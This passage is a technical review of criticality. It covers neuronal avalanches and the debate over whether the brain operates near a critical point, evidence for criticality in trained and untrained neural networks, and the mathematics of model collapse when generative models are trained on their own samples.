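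The claim that critical networks process information better rests largely on dynamic range, the span of stimulus strengths that a network can tell apart. Researchers usually measure it as the ratio between the stimulus strengths that produce 90 per cent and 10 per cent of the full response, expressed in decibels. A hundredfold ratio is 20 decibels. In a subcritical network, the activity triggered by weak stimuli dies out before it has much effect, and in a supercritical one even modest stimuli produce the maximum response, so the range should be greatest in between. Shew, Plenz and colleagues tested this in 2009 by stimulating slices of rat cortex while using drugs to weaken either excitation or inhibition. The dynamic range was largest when spontaneous avalanches followed a power law.

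Stefens, Rajpal and colleagues (October 2026) extended the evidence to awake mice in *Arousal-informed neuronal avalanches operate near criticality*. They imaged thousands of neurons in the visual cortex and separated the activity into overlapping avalanches. Subnetworks differed in their distance from the critical point. The avalanches linked to arousal were the closest to it and had the best dynamic range.

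Sipling and colleagues object that studies of this kind show that good performance coincides with power laws, which can arise without a critical point. Criticality also may not always help. In the interview with Middlebrooks, Shew cites Viola Priesemann's work on a brain-inspired chip, in which being close to criticality brought no benefit on very simple tasks. Hengen adds that brain activity looks non-critical in recordings during trained, repetitive behaviour, such as when a rat presses a lever it has already pressed 25,000 times. He says the rat's activity returns to criticality when it walks away.

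### The set-point claim

In 2025 Hengen and Shew published the largest review of this evidence, *Is criticality a unified set-point of brain function?*, in *Neuron*. They analyse 143 datasets from papers published between 2003 and 2024 and argue that criticality is a homeostatic set point, a state the healthy brain keeps returning to, much as the body regulates its temperature. They attribute a long-standing controversy in the field to "a simple methodological choice" unrelated to the brain's dynamics.

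The choice of method changes the measured exponents. In human depth recordings, *Neuronal Avalanches Differ from Wakefulness to Deep Sleep* found that the fitted size exponent fell from about 3.1 to 1.3 as the time bins widened more than a hundredfold. Wide bins merge small avalanches into larger ones. *Measurement effects on critical scaling in neural systems* shows the same sensitivity in a simulation, where the underlying activity cannot have changed. The exponent relating the variance of a group of neurons to its size rose from 1.32 to 1.51 with wider bins. An exponent near 3/2 is therefore weak evidence by itself, but comparisons between conditions are still useful if the bins stay the same.

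If criticality is a set point, the brain should also return to it after being pushed away. Zhengyu Ma, Hengen and colleagues tested this in rats in 2019. When they deprived one eye of vision, avalanche statistics in the visual cortex moved away from criticality, then recovered over about a day. Negative feedback would produce this recovery, which is stronger evidence for self-tuning than a single reading near σ = 1.

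Sooter and colleagues, a group that includes Hengen and Shew, have since tried to measure distance from criticality more rigorously. They fit a recording with a model in which each value depends on earlier ones, then find the critical model that most resembles it. The distance is the rate, in bits per time step, at which further data would distinguish the two models. Their formula puts the signal with a factor of 0.99 at 0.0036 bits per step from a random walk, so an observer would need about 280 steps to collect one bit of evidence that it was not critical. For a factor of 0.9, the distance is ten times as great.

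They applied the method to the visual cortex of eight rats, with 96 to 240 hours of data from each, and to 13 recordings from mice. In both species the cortex was closest to criticality when the animals were awake and furthest from it in non-REM sleep, the stage that includes deep sleep. Earlier avalanche studies had given conflicting results on this. Those studies ignore the quiet periods between avalanches, which the new measure includes. However, the new measure overestimates the distance from criticality when activity is very bursty.

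Hengen makes larger claims in the interview with Middlebrooks. He describes ferrets that watched a single visual orientation for many hours, and says their initial distance from criticality accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in how much their neurons changed. He doesn't give the number of animals, which makes such a high figure hard to assess.

### Can noise pass the tests?

Jonathan Touboul and Alain Destexhe, the most persistent critics, raised their objection in *Can power-law scaling and neuronal avalanches arise from stochastic dynamics?* (2009). A random signal that drifts up and down crosses any fixed threshold at irregular intervals. An analyst who treats each excursion above the threshold as an avalanche can find a power-law distribution even though no unit has activated another.

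Researchers responded with a stricter test, the exponent relation. If size has exponent τ, duration has exponent α, and the average size of an avalanche grows with its duration T as T^γ, then in a scale-invariant system

(α − 1)/(τ − 1) = γ.

For the critical branching process, this is (2 − 1)/(3/2 − 1) = 2, which matches the T² growth derived above. Hengen, quoted in WashU's *Brain tunes itself to criticality, maximizing information processing* (2019), called the relation "the only true signature of criticality" so far.

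But Destexhe and Touboul (2021), in *Is There Sufficient Evidence for Criticality in Cortical Systems?*, found that systems away from criticality could also pass this test. A 2019 study by Antonio Fontenele and colleagues had found the same scaling in several species, in both living brains and slices. Destexhe and Touboul applied that study's method to simulations of the Brunel network, a standard model of cortex, and of unconnected neurons whose firing rates followed a shared random signal. All 32,000 avalanche distributions passed the test for a power law, and many choices of cut-off also satisfied the exponent relation. The relation should fail for these models in an infinitely large system with complete data, but real recordings always cut off the largest avalanches.

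Beggs answers both examples. He switched off the constant random input to the Brunel network, stimulated the network briefly and varied the strength of inhibition. Activity took longest to die away at an inhibition of 2.99, on the border between the active and inactive phases. The response carried the most information about the stimulus at nearly the same inhibition, estimated at 2.95 for large networks. Touboul and Destexhe had seen no peak because they measured only how varied the activity was, and noise adds variety without adding information. In the example with unconnected neurons, the power laws come from the random signal itself, so the model cannot explain why power laws in brain tissue vanish when drugs block communication between cells.

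That argument counts against unconnected neurons as a theory of the cortex. But the exponent relation is still not a test for criticality because, as Sipling and colleagues point out, it follows from scale invariance alone, whatever produces that invariance.

The newer distance measure has a related weakness, because a single recorded signal can reveal slow fluctuations but not whether the network generated them or received them from outside. Sooter and colleagues adopt a definition under which a random walk is exactly critical. Beggs excludes random walks because his version of the hypothesis requires criticality to emerge from interactions among neurons. Awake animals move and see changing scenes, so slow input might account for part of the difference between waking and sleep.

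### Unseen neurons and readings just below one

Even the best recordings capture a tiny fraction of the neurons in a brain. If an experimenter records one neuron in ten and counts how many recorded neurons each one activates, the average will be about σ/10, and a critical network will look strongly subcritical. Jens Wilting and Priesemann found a way to estimate σ despite the missing neurons. In a branching process, the correlation between activity now and activity k steps later falls as σ^k. Missing neurons weaken the correlations at all delays by the same factor, so the rate at which the correlations fall with k still gives σ.

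Their method gave an average of 0.9875 ± 0.0105 for recordings from eight monkeys, five rats and a cat. Beggs reports a most common value of 0.98 in hundreds of recordings from cultured neurons. In *Inferring global exponents in subsampled neural systems*, Conte and de Candia (2025) showed in simulations that partial sampling also distorts several avalanche exponents, while exponents based on the overall fluctuations of activity are less affected. Stefens and colleagues argue that a narrow field of view also makes networks look subcritical because it misses overlapping avalanches.

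Taken at face value, the readings are slightly below the critical point. The average cascade is 50 units at σ = 0.98 and 80 at σ = 0.9875, whereas an exactly critical process has no finite average. In practice the difference is hard to see. In the Poisson version of the branching process, a cascade of 1,000 units is only about 17 per cent less probable at σ = 0.98 than at σ = 1, and neuronal avalanches have typically spanned 1.5 to 3 orders of magnitude in size. An apparent power law in such data is therefore not enough to tell a critical network from one at σ = 0.98.

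Beggs considers such values compatible with the hypothesis, which requires the brain only to be near the critical point. A self-tuning network like the one in the calculation above would also settle just below 1. Shew goes further in the interview with Middlebrooks, saying that because a brain has thousands of parameters, its critical states form "a large volume" among them rather than a single point. The mathematics of Sooter and colleagues supports a weaker claim, that the critical states in their models form a surface with one dimension fewer than the space of parameters. A model in which each value depends on the previous n values is critical only if its n coefficients sum to exactly 1. Many combinations of coefficients satisfy that condition, but some process still has to maintain it.

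### Which transition?

The values that Beggs and Plenz reported fit a transition between sustained activity and an absorbing silent state, but the awake cortex never falls silent. In waking mice, Sooter and colleagues found an avalanche size exponent of 1.50, as the branching process predicts, but a duration exponent of 1.56 instead of 2. Fontenele and colleagues placed the critical point between synchronized and unsynchronized firing. Two members of that team, Mauro Copelli and Pedro Carelli, acknowledged to Quanta Magazine (2019) that data from awake mice challenged the idea that the brain tends to stay near this point, but suggested that poor sleep might have affected the animals. *Modeling neuronal avalanches and long-range temporal correlations* proposes that the transition is instead the onset of collective oscillations.

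Shew's definition covers several types of criticality. It can therefore accommodate conflicting results, but this also makes the general hypothesis harder to refute, because a recording that rules out one type of transition doesn't rule out the others. A fixed critical state may also not be enough to explain brain activity. *How the brain dances across critical boundaries* (Sederberg, 2026) discusses a model tuned to criticality that reproduces much of how brain regions' activity varies together but misses occasional large reorganizations. Adding a control signal that moves the model around near the critical point accounts for them.

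Sipling and colleagues doubt that power laws require a transition. Neurons fire quickly but replenish their energy and transmitter slowly, so the supplies at any moment depend on past firing. In simulations, this "memory" produced power laws throughout a broad phase. In one model, they persisted as the timescale of the resources varied from about 25 to 82 units. Below that range there was little activity, and above it activity was perpetual. The day-long recovery of the visual cortex also fits this account, since the slow variables would take time to rebuild after a disturbance.

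One proposed experiment could separate the two explanations by gradually slowing the energy supply of cultured neurons, using a drug that blocks the breakdown of sugar, and recording the avalanches at each dose. The network's power laws should soon give way to exponential distributions if it depends on a critical point, but persist if it lies within a broad phase. The recordings would have to follow each dose quickly, because a self-tuning network might adjust to the drug and restore its power laws, in which case both explanations would predict the same result.

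## Whether ordinary training leaves networks near a critical point

To isolate the effect of training a model on its own outputs, researchers need to know whether ordinary training, on data and labels from people or some other outside source, leaves a network near a critical point. If it does, finding a self-trained model there would reveal nothing about the effect of self-training. The answer depends on whether the network is studied across optimizer steps or across layers. Across optimizer steps, training often settles at a threshold of stability. Across layers, networks start near a critical point by design, but training moves them away from it in most measurements so far.

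### Signals in an untrained network

Before training, designers typically draw each weight in a layer of N neurons at random from a bell curve with variance v/N, so v sets how strongly one layer drives the next. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, showed that such networks have an ordered phase and a chaotic one. In the ordered phase, where v is small, any two inputs become more alike with each layer. A deep enough network then computes nearly the same representation for every input, so it is degenerate before any training. In the chaotic phase, where v is large, two nearly identical inputs drift apart until their representations have little in common.

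Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, worked out how quickly this happens. Once the overall signal strength has settled, each layer multiplies the squared difference between two similar inputs by

χ = v · E[φ′(z)²],

where φ′(z) is the slope of a neuron's response curve at its summed input z, and E is the average over neurons. The boundary between the phases lies at χ = 1. Since χ applies to the squared difference, the Lyapunov exponent is λ = ½ ln χ, which is zero at the boundary. With χ = 0.9, only 0.5 per cent of the squared difference remains after 50 layers. With χ = 0.99, 61 per cent remains. The difference fades over a distance of about −1/ln χ layers, which is roughly 10 layers in the first case and 100 in the second, and this distance grows without limit as χ approaches 1.

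Gradients travel backward through the same weights, so χ also affects learning. At χ = 0.9, the mean squared gradient shrinks about 38,000-fold over 100 layers, and the early layers barely learn. At χ = 1.1, it grows about 14,000-fold, and the updates become unstable. Schoenholz and colleagues trained networks on images of digits and on small photographs, and training worked only when the depth was not much greater than the fading distance. Very deep networks of this type therefore have to start close to the boundary.

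Starting at a critical point makes it possible to train very deep networks, but it does not ensure that they perform well on new data. *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs* (2018) extended the theory to convolutional networks, which pass small filters over an image, and trained plain ones that were thousands of layers deep. In every run that finished, the network learned its training images perfectly, but accuracy on new images fell as depth increased. Networks can also be trained without a critical point. Dropout, a common technique that turns off random neurons during training, removes the critical point because two copies of the same input never fully agree when they lose different neurons. Schoenholz and colleagues could still train networks with dropout if the networks were not too deep.

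### Avalanches across layers

An exponent near zero is only a proxy for criticality. In *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains* (2025), Ghavasieh, Vila-Miñana, John Beggs and colleagues applied the stricter tests that neuroscientists use on avalanches. They fed a weak random signal into an untrained network and tracked its strength from layer to layer. They defined the avalanche's duration as the number of layers over which the signal stayed above its starting strength, and its size as the total excess over those layers.

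Their networks had 3,000 layers of 25 to 1,000 neurons each, and they collected about four million avalanches at each width. Near v = 1, sizes followed a power law over more than three orders of magnitude and durations over more than two. As the networks grew wider, the exponents approached 1.34 for size and 1.53 for duration. Under the exponent relation, average size should grow with duration to the power 1.58, and the measured value in the widest network was 1.53. Avalanches of different durations also had the same shape after rescaling. The size and duration exponents differ from the 3/2 and 2 of a branching process but match those of Barkhausen noise, the crackling signal a magnet produces as its regions reverse their magnetization.

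This is the most thorough test of criticality in an artificial network so far, but the researchers chose v for each width to give the straightest power law, so the straightness itself is weak evidence. They did not choose v to make the exponents agree or to produce the common shape.

But these networks were untrained, and Ghavasieh and colleagues do not expect trained networks to remain near criticality, because a task introduces its own characteristic scales. They also found that closeness to the order–chaos boundary was a poor guide to which networks would learn. Most networks on that boundary train badly when the biases (constant inputs to each neuron) vary more than a little. Susceptibility, which measures how much the signal strength changes when v changes slightly, was a better guide. It diverges at v = 1 when there are no biases. Adding biases makes the peak finite but leaves it near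 v = 1, while the order–chaos boundary moves elsewhere.

### The edge of stability

Gradient descent also has a threshold, which depends on the size of its updates. On the bowl-shaped loss described earlier, each update multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature, so the bottom stops being an attractor when h exceeds 2/η. With η = 0.1, the threshold is h = 20, and at h = 21 the loss is 45 times larger after 20 updates.

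The curvature of a network's loss changes as the weights move, unlike that of a quadratic bowl. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* reported in 2021 that the sharpness, the curvature in the steepest direction, rises during training until it reaches 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then hovers at or just above that value. The loss goes up and down from step to step but still falls over longer periods. On a quadratic bowl, the loss grows exponentially when the sharpness is above 2/η, as *Self-Stabilization* (2022) notes, so something must be keeping the network's sharpness near that value.

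The mechanism is negative feedback, which Farid summarizes in two equations. Training steadily raises the sharpness. Once the sharpness passes 2/η, the weights swing back and forth across the valley, and the larger swings carry them toward flatter parts of the loss. The sharpness then falls, the swings die down, and the cycle starts again. Avalanches lower the slope of the sandpile in a similar way.

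Farid trained a one-block transformer, a small version of the standard language-model architecture, three times at each of 56 learning rates between 0.02 and 4. In the 144 runs that did not diverge, the final sharpness was between 0 and 21 per cent above the threshold, with a median of 7 per cent. In 26 runs that he examined more closely, the curvature along the direction in which the weights moved averaged within 0.2 per cent of 2/η. Small differences in the weights changed by a factor of between 0.9998 and 1.019 over two updates, so the Lyapunov exponent of the training process was close to zero.

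Ordinary training can thus tune itself to a marginal state. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) shows that, in two-layer linear networks, the oscillation sets in continuously as the learning rate passes the threshold. But the threshold exists only because the optimizer takes discrete steps, and it grows without bound as the steps shrink toward zero. It is also not directly related to whether a signal fades or grows across the layers. These results are for gradient descent on the whole training set. Most training uses small random batches, for which the 2021 paper found only indications of a similar effect, which does not centre on the sharpness.

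### Eighty image classifiers

The main evidence that trained networks lie close to criticality on the layer clock comes from the 2025 paper by Vock and Meisel. They studied 80 published image classifiers trained on ImageNet-1k, a set of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. For each network, they computed σ by dividing the average activity of the output layer by that of the input layer, and λ from the small change to the input that alters the output most.

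All 80 networks had a λ above zero, which Vock and Meisel classify as supercritical. But λ was closer to zero in the more accurate networks, and it tended to fall over the decade in which the models appeared (rank correlation with year −0.46). Vock and Meisel conclude that progress in network design has implicitly driven successful networks toward criticality.

Newer networks are also larger, so Vock and Meisel fitted mixed-effects models, which are regressions that give each of the 21 architecture families its own baseline and estimate how much of the remaining variation each measure explains. The distance of σ from 1 and the value of λ explained 32 to 50 per cent of the variance in accuracy, while the number of parameters and the number of modules explained 7 to 20 per cent. All four together explained just over 60 per cent. Adding the family baselines raised this above 87 per cent in every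 model, so much of the variation is also associated with the choice of architecture. A feature such as a shortcut between layers could improve accuracy and reduce λ independently.

For some models, the library that supplied them had published a second set of weights from an improved training recipe, which allowed a comparison with the architecture held fixed. The new weights raised accuracy by a median of 2.8 per cent and brought σ closer to 1 by a median of 0.10. The shift in σ varied widely between models, with an interquartile range of 0.46.

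Both σ and λ depend on the scale of a network's outputs. A classifier picks the category with the highest output, so doubling the weights and biases of its last layer changes none of its choices, but it doubles σ and raises λ. Ordinary training tends to enlarge the outputs in this way, because the usual loss keeps falling as the correct output rises further above the others. Some of the excess over the critical value may therefore reflect the scale of the outputs rather than how signals spread.

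The other weakness is that λ measures growth along the most sensitive direction, where differences grow even in a critical network if it is not very deep. In an extremely wide linear network with random weights exactly at the boundary, a typical difference keeps its size, but the most sensitive direction gives λ = 0.17 with 10 layers and 0.03 with 100. A small positive λ is therefore compatible with the critical point, and greater depth alone makes a network look closer to it. Vock and Meisel partly guard against this by repeating the comparison with the total stretching, not divided by depth, which also fell as accuracy rose.

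### Holding a network at the critical value

An experiment that changes λ directly gives better evidence than a comparison of published models. Vock and Meisel added a penalty to the training loss,

loss = classification loss + α(λ − λ_target)²,

where α sets the strength of the penalty. They trained a small network to classify handwritten digits from four different random initializations. Without the penalty, λ was positive throughout. With a target of zero, λ stayed near zero and accuracy improved for all four initializations. They also tried targets of −0.2 and 0.2, and accuracy was best at λ = 0 with a moderate α.

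Results were worse at a negative target, which counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that any reduction in a network's sensitivity to its input helps. The experiment tested only three targets, so it cannot locate the optimum precisely. Even an optimum near zero would not establish a phase transition there, because that requires evidence of how the network's behaviour changes with its size.

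Their continual-learning experiment gave a larger effect. A network learned 2,000 tasks in succession, each requiring it to tell two ImageNet categories apart. Under standard training it gradually lost the ability to learn new tasks, and λ rose well above zero. Continual backpropagation, an existing remedy that resets neurons that contribute little, preserved accuracy and kept λ closer to zero, more so at higher reset rates. The penalty on λ achieved the same accuracy without resetting any neurons, and the results of both methods fell on a single curve of accuracy against λ. This is good evidence that excessive sensitivity causes much of the damage, or at least that correcting it is enough to prevent the damage. The experiment also shows that prolonged ordinary training moved the network away from the critical value, and the penalty had to counteract this drift.

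The 2026 paper by Vock and Meisel confirms that tendency but complicates the claim about performance. Instead of a penalty, it uses the local feedback rule described earlier, which adjusts each neuron's connections without information about the rest of the network. If a neuron's output varies across a batch of images by more than a threshold, the rule treats the neuron as strongly active and weakens some of its incoming connections. In networks with nine hidden layers, the rule brought σ to 1 and λ close to 0 from starting coupling strengths between a quarter of the usual value and twice that value.

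σ reaches 1 because the threshold equals the average activity of the input layer. Every neuron adjusts until it is about as active as the input, and when all layers are equally active, σ is 1 by definition. The design determines λ less directly. The experiment shows that local negative feedback can hold a network at an operating point, but the designer chose that point by setting the threshold.

The digit classifiers that drifted above the critical point without the rule were also the most accurate. When Vock and Meisel alternated the rule with gradient descent, stronger versions held λ closer to zero, but each increase in strength lowered accuracy. The rule's weight updates partly opposed those from gradient descent. Vock and Meisel attribute the contrast with their earlier result to the penalty sharing a single loss with the task, which lets the optimizer search for weights that serve both,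 whereas the local rule adjusts weights without regard to the task. If that is right, good performance depends as much on how a network reaches the critical value as on being there.

### Recurrent networks and language models

Training affects other kinds of networks differently. Ren and Feng (2026), in *Towards Critical Branching Mechanism in Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained LSTMs with 8 to 128 hidden units to classify film reviews as positive or negative. LSTMs read a text one token at a time and carry a hidden state forward. Ren and Feng counted a unit as active whenever its value was far from its average, and estimated σ with the method Wilting and Priesemann developed for brain recordings.

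In the smallest networks, σ rose during training and reached about 0.9 near the point of best performance. Larger networks had lower values and stayed clearly subcritical. Even 0.9 is some way from criticality, since it implies an average cascade of 10 units, compared with 80 for the average cortical recording. Most networks reached about 87 per cent accuracy whatever their size, so being nearer to the critical point had no obvious advantage. The estimates of σ may also be too high, because a review supplies new input at every step, and a persistent theme in the text would create correlations that the network did not generate.

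Avalanches in the smallest networks followed a power law, but its exponent varied with the threshold for activity. Ren and Feng propose an explanation that does not require a critical network. If each review produces a branching process with its own σ below 1, a mixture of many of these processes can follow a power law even though no single process does. The match to a power law depends on some reviews having a σ close to 1.

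Farid measured how much each layer of two small Pythia transformers stretched small disturbances at successive points in training. He took the most sensitive direction in each layer and subtracted the growth in the overall signal. In the 70-million-parameter model, the average exponent per layer rose from 0.75 to 2.32, so the stretching grew from about twofold to tenfold. In the 160-million-parameter model, it rose from 0.59 to 2.17. Both averages were still rising at the last checkpoint.

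The network as a whole changed much less. Its exponent, averaged over depth, rose from 0.87 to about 1.1 in the smaller model and from 0.45 to 0.58 in the larger. During training, the direction one layer stretched most was less and less often the one the next layer stretched most, so the effects did not multiply. Both models ended further from λ = 0 than they began. The exponent again follows the most sensitive direction in a fairly shallow network, so its change over training is more informative than its positive sign. Farid used only eight prompts of 16 tokens each, and nobody has reported the same measurement for a large language model.

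### Cascades in the gradients

Other studies look for avalanches in the weight updates made during training. Wang (2026), in *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers*, places every parameter's gradient at one moment on the nodes of an artificial random graph. Any node whose value is among the largest tenth passes 30 per cent of it to its neighbours, which may push them over the threshold in turn. The size of the cascade grows with the number of parameters N as N^D, so if D = 1, a model with twice as many parameters has cascades twice as large.

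Wang applied the probe to grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but suddenly begins to answer new ones correctly much later. In small transformers learning addition modulo 59, D fell from 1.12 before they generalized to 0.92 afterward. D stayed above 1 in runs that never generalized, and the two groups' values began to differ 100 to 200 passes through the data before accuracy on new examples improved. In a simpler network learning a two-input logic function, D rose from below 1 to above it. Wang interprets D = 1 as a candidate critical state that attracts both systems.

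The probe may well give early warning of generalization, but the interpretation of D = 1 is doubtful. Wang reports that uncorrelated random numbers on the same graph also give D close to 1. This is expected if each later step activates a similar share of nodes at every model size, because a tenth of the nodes are always active at the start and the cascade would then be proportional to N. The transformers also crossed D = 1 without settling there.

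A follow-up, *Finite-Size Gradient Transport in Large Language Model Pretraining* (Wang and Du, 2026), applied the probe to two families of language models, Pico-LM and Pythia, and found D = 0.99 and 1.00 through most of training. Wang and Du state that D near 1 does not establish criticality by itself, and they explicitly decline to infer self-organized criticality. They did not find the sharp crossings seen in the grokking experiments, and D had no significant association with how performance scaled with model size. The probe's cascades also run on a copy of the gradients, over a graph unrelated to the network's own connections, so they never take place during training itself.

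### A claim of self-organized criticality

Gokden (2026) makes the boldest claim, in *PLDR-LLMs Reason at Self-Organized Criticality*, about a language model with an unusual attention mechanism. He trained 110-million-parameter versions under different learning-rate schedules. Five produced readable English and averaged 39 to 40 per cent on a set of standard tests. Two others, trained with lower peak learning rates, reached a lower training loss but averaged about 36 per cent, and the sample he prints from one of them is a string of unrelated words. He classifies the successful models as near-critical and the failures as subcritical.

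The striking difference between the two groups does not show self-organization, which requires activity to alter the couplings. *p-Adic statistical field theory of fluctuation effects in hierarchical neural networks* (2026) calls avalanches by themselves "a probe, not a mechanism". In Gokden's experiments, the outcome depended on settings he chose. At a peak learning rate of 0.001, the model succeeded when the rate was raised to its peak over 1,000 steps, but when this took 2,000 steps, the loss spiked violently and the model failed.

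Gokden's measure of criticality also gave unexpected results. He compares certain internal tensors (arrays of numbers that shape the model's attention) between runs and divides the typical difference by their average value. The result was below 0.03 in all five successful models and above 15 in the two subcritical ones. Small values mean that these tensors hardly change when the text does, but a system is most sensitive to small disturbances when it is at a critical point.

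## Generative models trained on their own samples

A generative model produces new examples like those it learned from. When each model is trained on the output of the one before it, errors can build up from one generation to the next. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues call this outcome model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). The model loses rare content in the early stage, and by the late stage its distribution bears little resemblance to the original and often has much less variety.

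Researchers have traced collapse to three causes: finite samples, models that cannot represent the data exactly, and imperfect training. Finite samples alone are enough to cause it, even if every model copies its training data perfectly.

### How chance removes rare answers

Suppose people give a certain answer 1 per cent of the time. A training set of 100 samples lacks that answer with probability 0.99^100, or about 0.37. If the answer is missing, a model trained to copy the frequencies in the set gives it a probability of zero, so it never appears again. If the answer survives the first round, it has a similar risk of being lost in the next, and after ten rounds it has disappeared in about 84 per cent of cases.

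While an answer is rare, each copy in one training set leads on average to one copy in the next. The number of copies therefore follows a critical branching process (σ = 1) across model generations. This gives "critical" an exact meaning on the only timescale for which Farid listed none. But σ equals 1 only because unbiased sampling preserves average frequencies. No feedback keeps σ at 1, and only about 2 per cent of such answers survive 100 generations.

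The diversity of a whole distribution can be measured as the chance V that two random outputs differ, which equals 1 − Σp². Two outputs of a successor copy the same training example with probability 1/N, where N is the number of examples, and then they match. Otherwise they copy different examples, which differ as often as two outputs of the previous model. The expected diversity therefore shrinks by a constant factor:

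V′ = (1 − 1/N) V.

With N = 100, it halves in 69 rounds. Population geneticists call this process genetic drift. Gene variants disappear from a small population because each generation inherits a random sample of the previous generation's genes.

Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, prove the formula for a simplified language model that learns separate next-token frequencies for each context (the preceding text). They also prove that the expected number of rounds until one token holds all the probability is between roughly N and N², and in their simulations it was close to N. N is the number of examples of a single context, so it can be small even in a huge corpus.

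Real language models apply what they learn in one context to others and give almost every token some probability, so a word that drops out of one training set may still come back. Shumailov and colleagues reply that computers store weights with limited precision, so any model has finitely many states and must eventually reach one it cannot leave (an absorbing state). Their argument assumes unlimited time, so it can't be used to predict how soon collapse arrives.

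### The same loss in a bell curve

Continuous data behave in the same way. Suppose each generation fits a normal distribution to N samples by maximum likelihood, which means taking the samples' mean and their average squared distance from that mean. The sample mean misses the true mean by a random amount with variance s²/N, where s² is the true variance. The samples lie closer to their own mean than to the true one, and the expected fitted variance is smaller by just that amount:

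s² − s²/N = (1 − 1/N) s².

The factor is the same as for discrete answers. After 100 rounds with N = 100, the expected variance is 37 per cent of the original.

The variance that the curve loses becomes variance in its position, which shifts a little each round. On average, the curve's remaining variance and the variance of its position add up to the original variance, so the curve ends as a spike whose position varies from run to run as much as a single draw from the original data. Similarly, when the answers are discrete, only one remains in the end, and each answer's chance of being the one that remains equals its share of the original human answers.

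Dividing by N − 1 instead of N, the usual statistical correction, keeps the expected variance constant but does not prevent collapse. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but the typical variance still shrinks, just as a rise of 10 per cent followed by a fall of 10 per cent leaves 99 per cent. With N = 100, the median variance after 100 rounds is about 36 per cent of the original, while a few runs with much larger variance keep the average unchanged. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance goes to zero with probability 1 even with the correction. *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (Bertrand, Bose and colleagues, 2023) shows that the expected spread shrinks geometrically in any number of dimensions, and more slowly for larger samples.

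### Drift and sharpening

Drift becomes negligible in large samples. With a million independent samples per round, diversity takes about 690,000 rounds to halve. Larger samples don't slow systematic sharpening. Sampling a normal distribution at temperature T multiplies its variance by T, so at T = 0.9 the variance halves in fewer than seven rounds. Truncated sampling and curation that favours typical examples have a similar effect. Sumit and colleagues found that truncation was one of two causes of the falling entropy of Qwen3-1.7B.

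A developer can counter drift by drawing more samples in each generation than in the last. If the samples number 100, 200, 300 and so on, the losses of 1/100, 1/200 and 1/300 still add up without limit, although very slowly. If the samples grow with the square of the generation number (100, 400, 900 and so on), the losses add up to only 1.6 per cent. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) reports that increasing the sample size can prevent collapse but that biased estimates require faster growth. Extra samples do not help if the bias stays the same at every sample size, as it does with a low temperature.

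### What fresh data changes

Now suppose that a share α of each training set comes fresh from people. The expected distribution p̄ then moves toward the human one, p*:

p̄′ = αp* + (1 − α)p̄.

Each round multiplies the expected deviation from p* by 1 − α, so with 10 per cent fresh data this deviation halves in about seven rounds. Losing a category is also no longer an absorbing state, because fresh data can bring the missing answer back. Ten fresh examples include it with a probability of nearly 10 per cent, so it reappears after about ten rounds on average.

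Drift still removes a fraction 1/N of the diversity each round, but fresh data now restore about 2α of the shortfall from the human level, because either of the two outputs being compared may come from a fresh example. For small α, these effects balance when diversity is near 2αN/(1 + 2αN) of the human level. One fresh example among 100 maintains about two-thirds of that level, and ten maintain 95 per cent. Ten among a million would also maintain 95 per cent, because the balance against drift depends on the number of fresh examples, αN, rather than their share, α.

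The share of fresh data does matter when sampling sharpens the distribution. Suppose people give two answers with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the model samples at a temperature of 0.5. Without fresh data, the probability of the more common answer rises to 1. It settles at 0.75 if half the data is fresh, and at 0.96 if a tenth is. In the last case the less common answer remains, but its probability is 0.04 instead of 0.4.

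Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, analyse the same contest for any number of categories. Human and synthetic examples join a growing pool in a fixed ratio μ, and in the long run the model's distribution θ follows

dθ/dt = τ(θ) − θ + μ(θ₀ − θ) + ε.

Here θ₀ is the human distribution, τ applies the sampling temperature and ε is the training error. The term τ(θ) − θ pulls the model toward its own sharpened output, and the μ term pulls it back. Earlier work by members of the same group found that without fresh data, the model approaches either a single outcome or a uniform distribution over all outcomes.

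That earlier work also derived a sufficient ratio of human data, but it measured error by Euclidean distance. With many categories, this distance can be tiny even between distributions that don't overlap. If one distribution covers half of 10,000 categories evenly and another covers the other half, the Euclidean distance between them is only 0.02. Marchi and colleagues instead use the Fisher–Rao distance, which depends on the overlap between two distributions and is at its maximum in this example. Under their assumptions, keeping the error proportional to 1/n for n categories takes a ratio μ that grows slightly faster than n^2.5, whereas the Euclidean analysis suggested growth proportional to n.

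They conclude that preventing collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied. But their theorem gives a sufficient amount, which can far exceed the necessary one. For ten equally common categories and a temperature of 1, the condition requires more than 200 human examples for every synthetic one. At that temperature, sampling does not sharpen the distribution, and any positive share of fresh human data brings the expected distribution back to the human one.

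### Replacing data or accumulating them

In the setups described so far, each generation discards the synthetic data of earlier ones. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues point out in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that data on the web tend to accumulate instead. Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens and its third on 15 trillion.

They compare the policies in linear regression, where each model learns a linear relation from noisy labels and then labels the same inputs for its successor, with new noise. Let E be the expected error of the first model, which trains on real data. The error after n generations depends on what happens to the old data:

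| Policy | Error after n generations | n = 10 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace all data each time | nE | 10E | 1,000E |
| Replace all data, but with a larger synthetic set each time | (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)E | 2.9E | 7.5E |
| Keep everything | (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)E | 1.55E | 1.64E |

The last sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645. The nth batch makes up 1/n of the pool when it arrives, so its noise shifts the fit by 1/n as much as it would alone, which adds 1/n² to the squared error. Later batches reproduce the shifted fit without correcting it. The error stays bounded even though the share of real data in the pool falls toward zero. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the result beyond linear regression.

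The same reasoning applies to discrete answers. If every generation adds 100 samples to the pool, the expected diversity never falls below 98.4 per cent of its original value. But the pool preserves only the variety in its first, human-made batch, so any answer missing from that batch stays missing.

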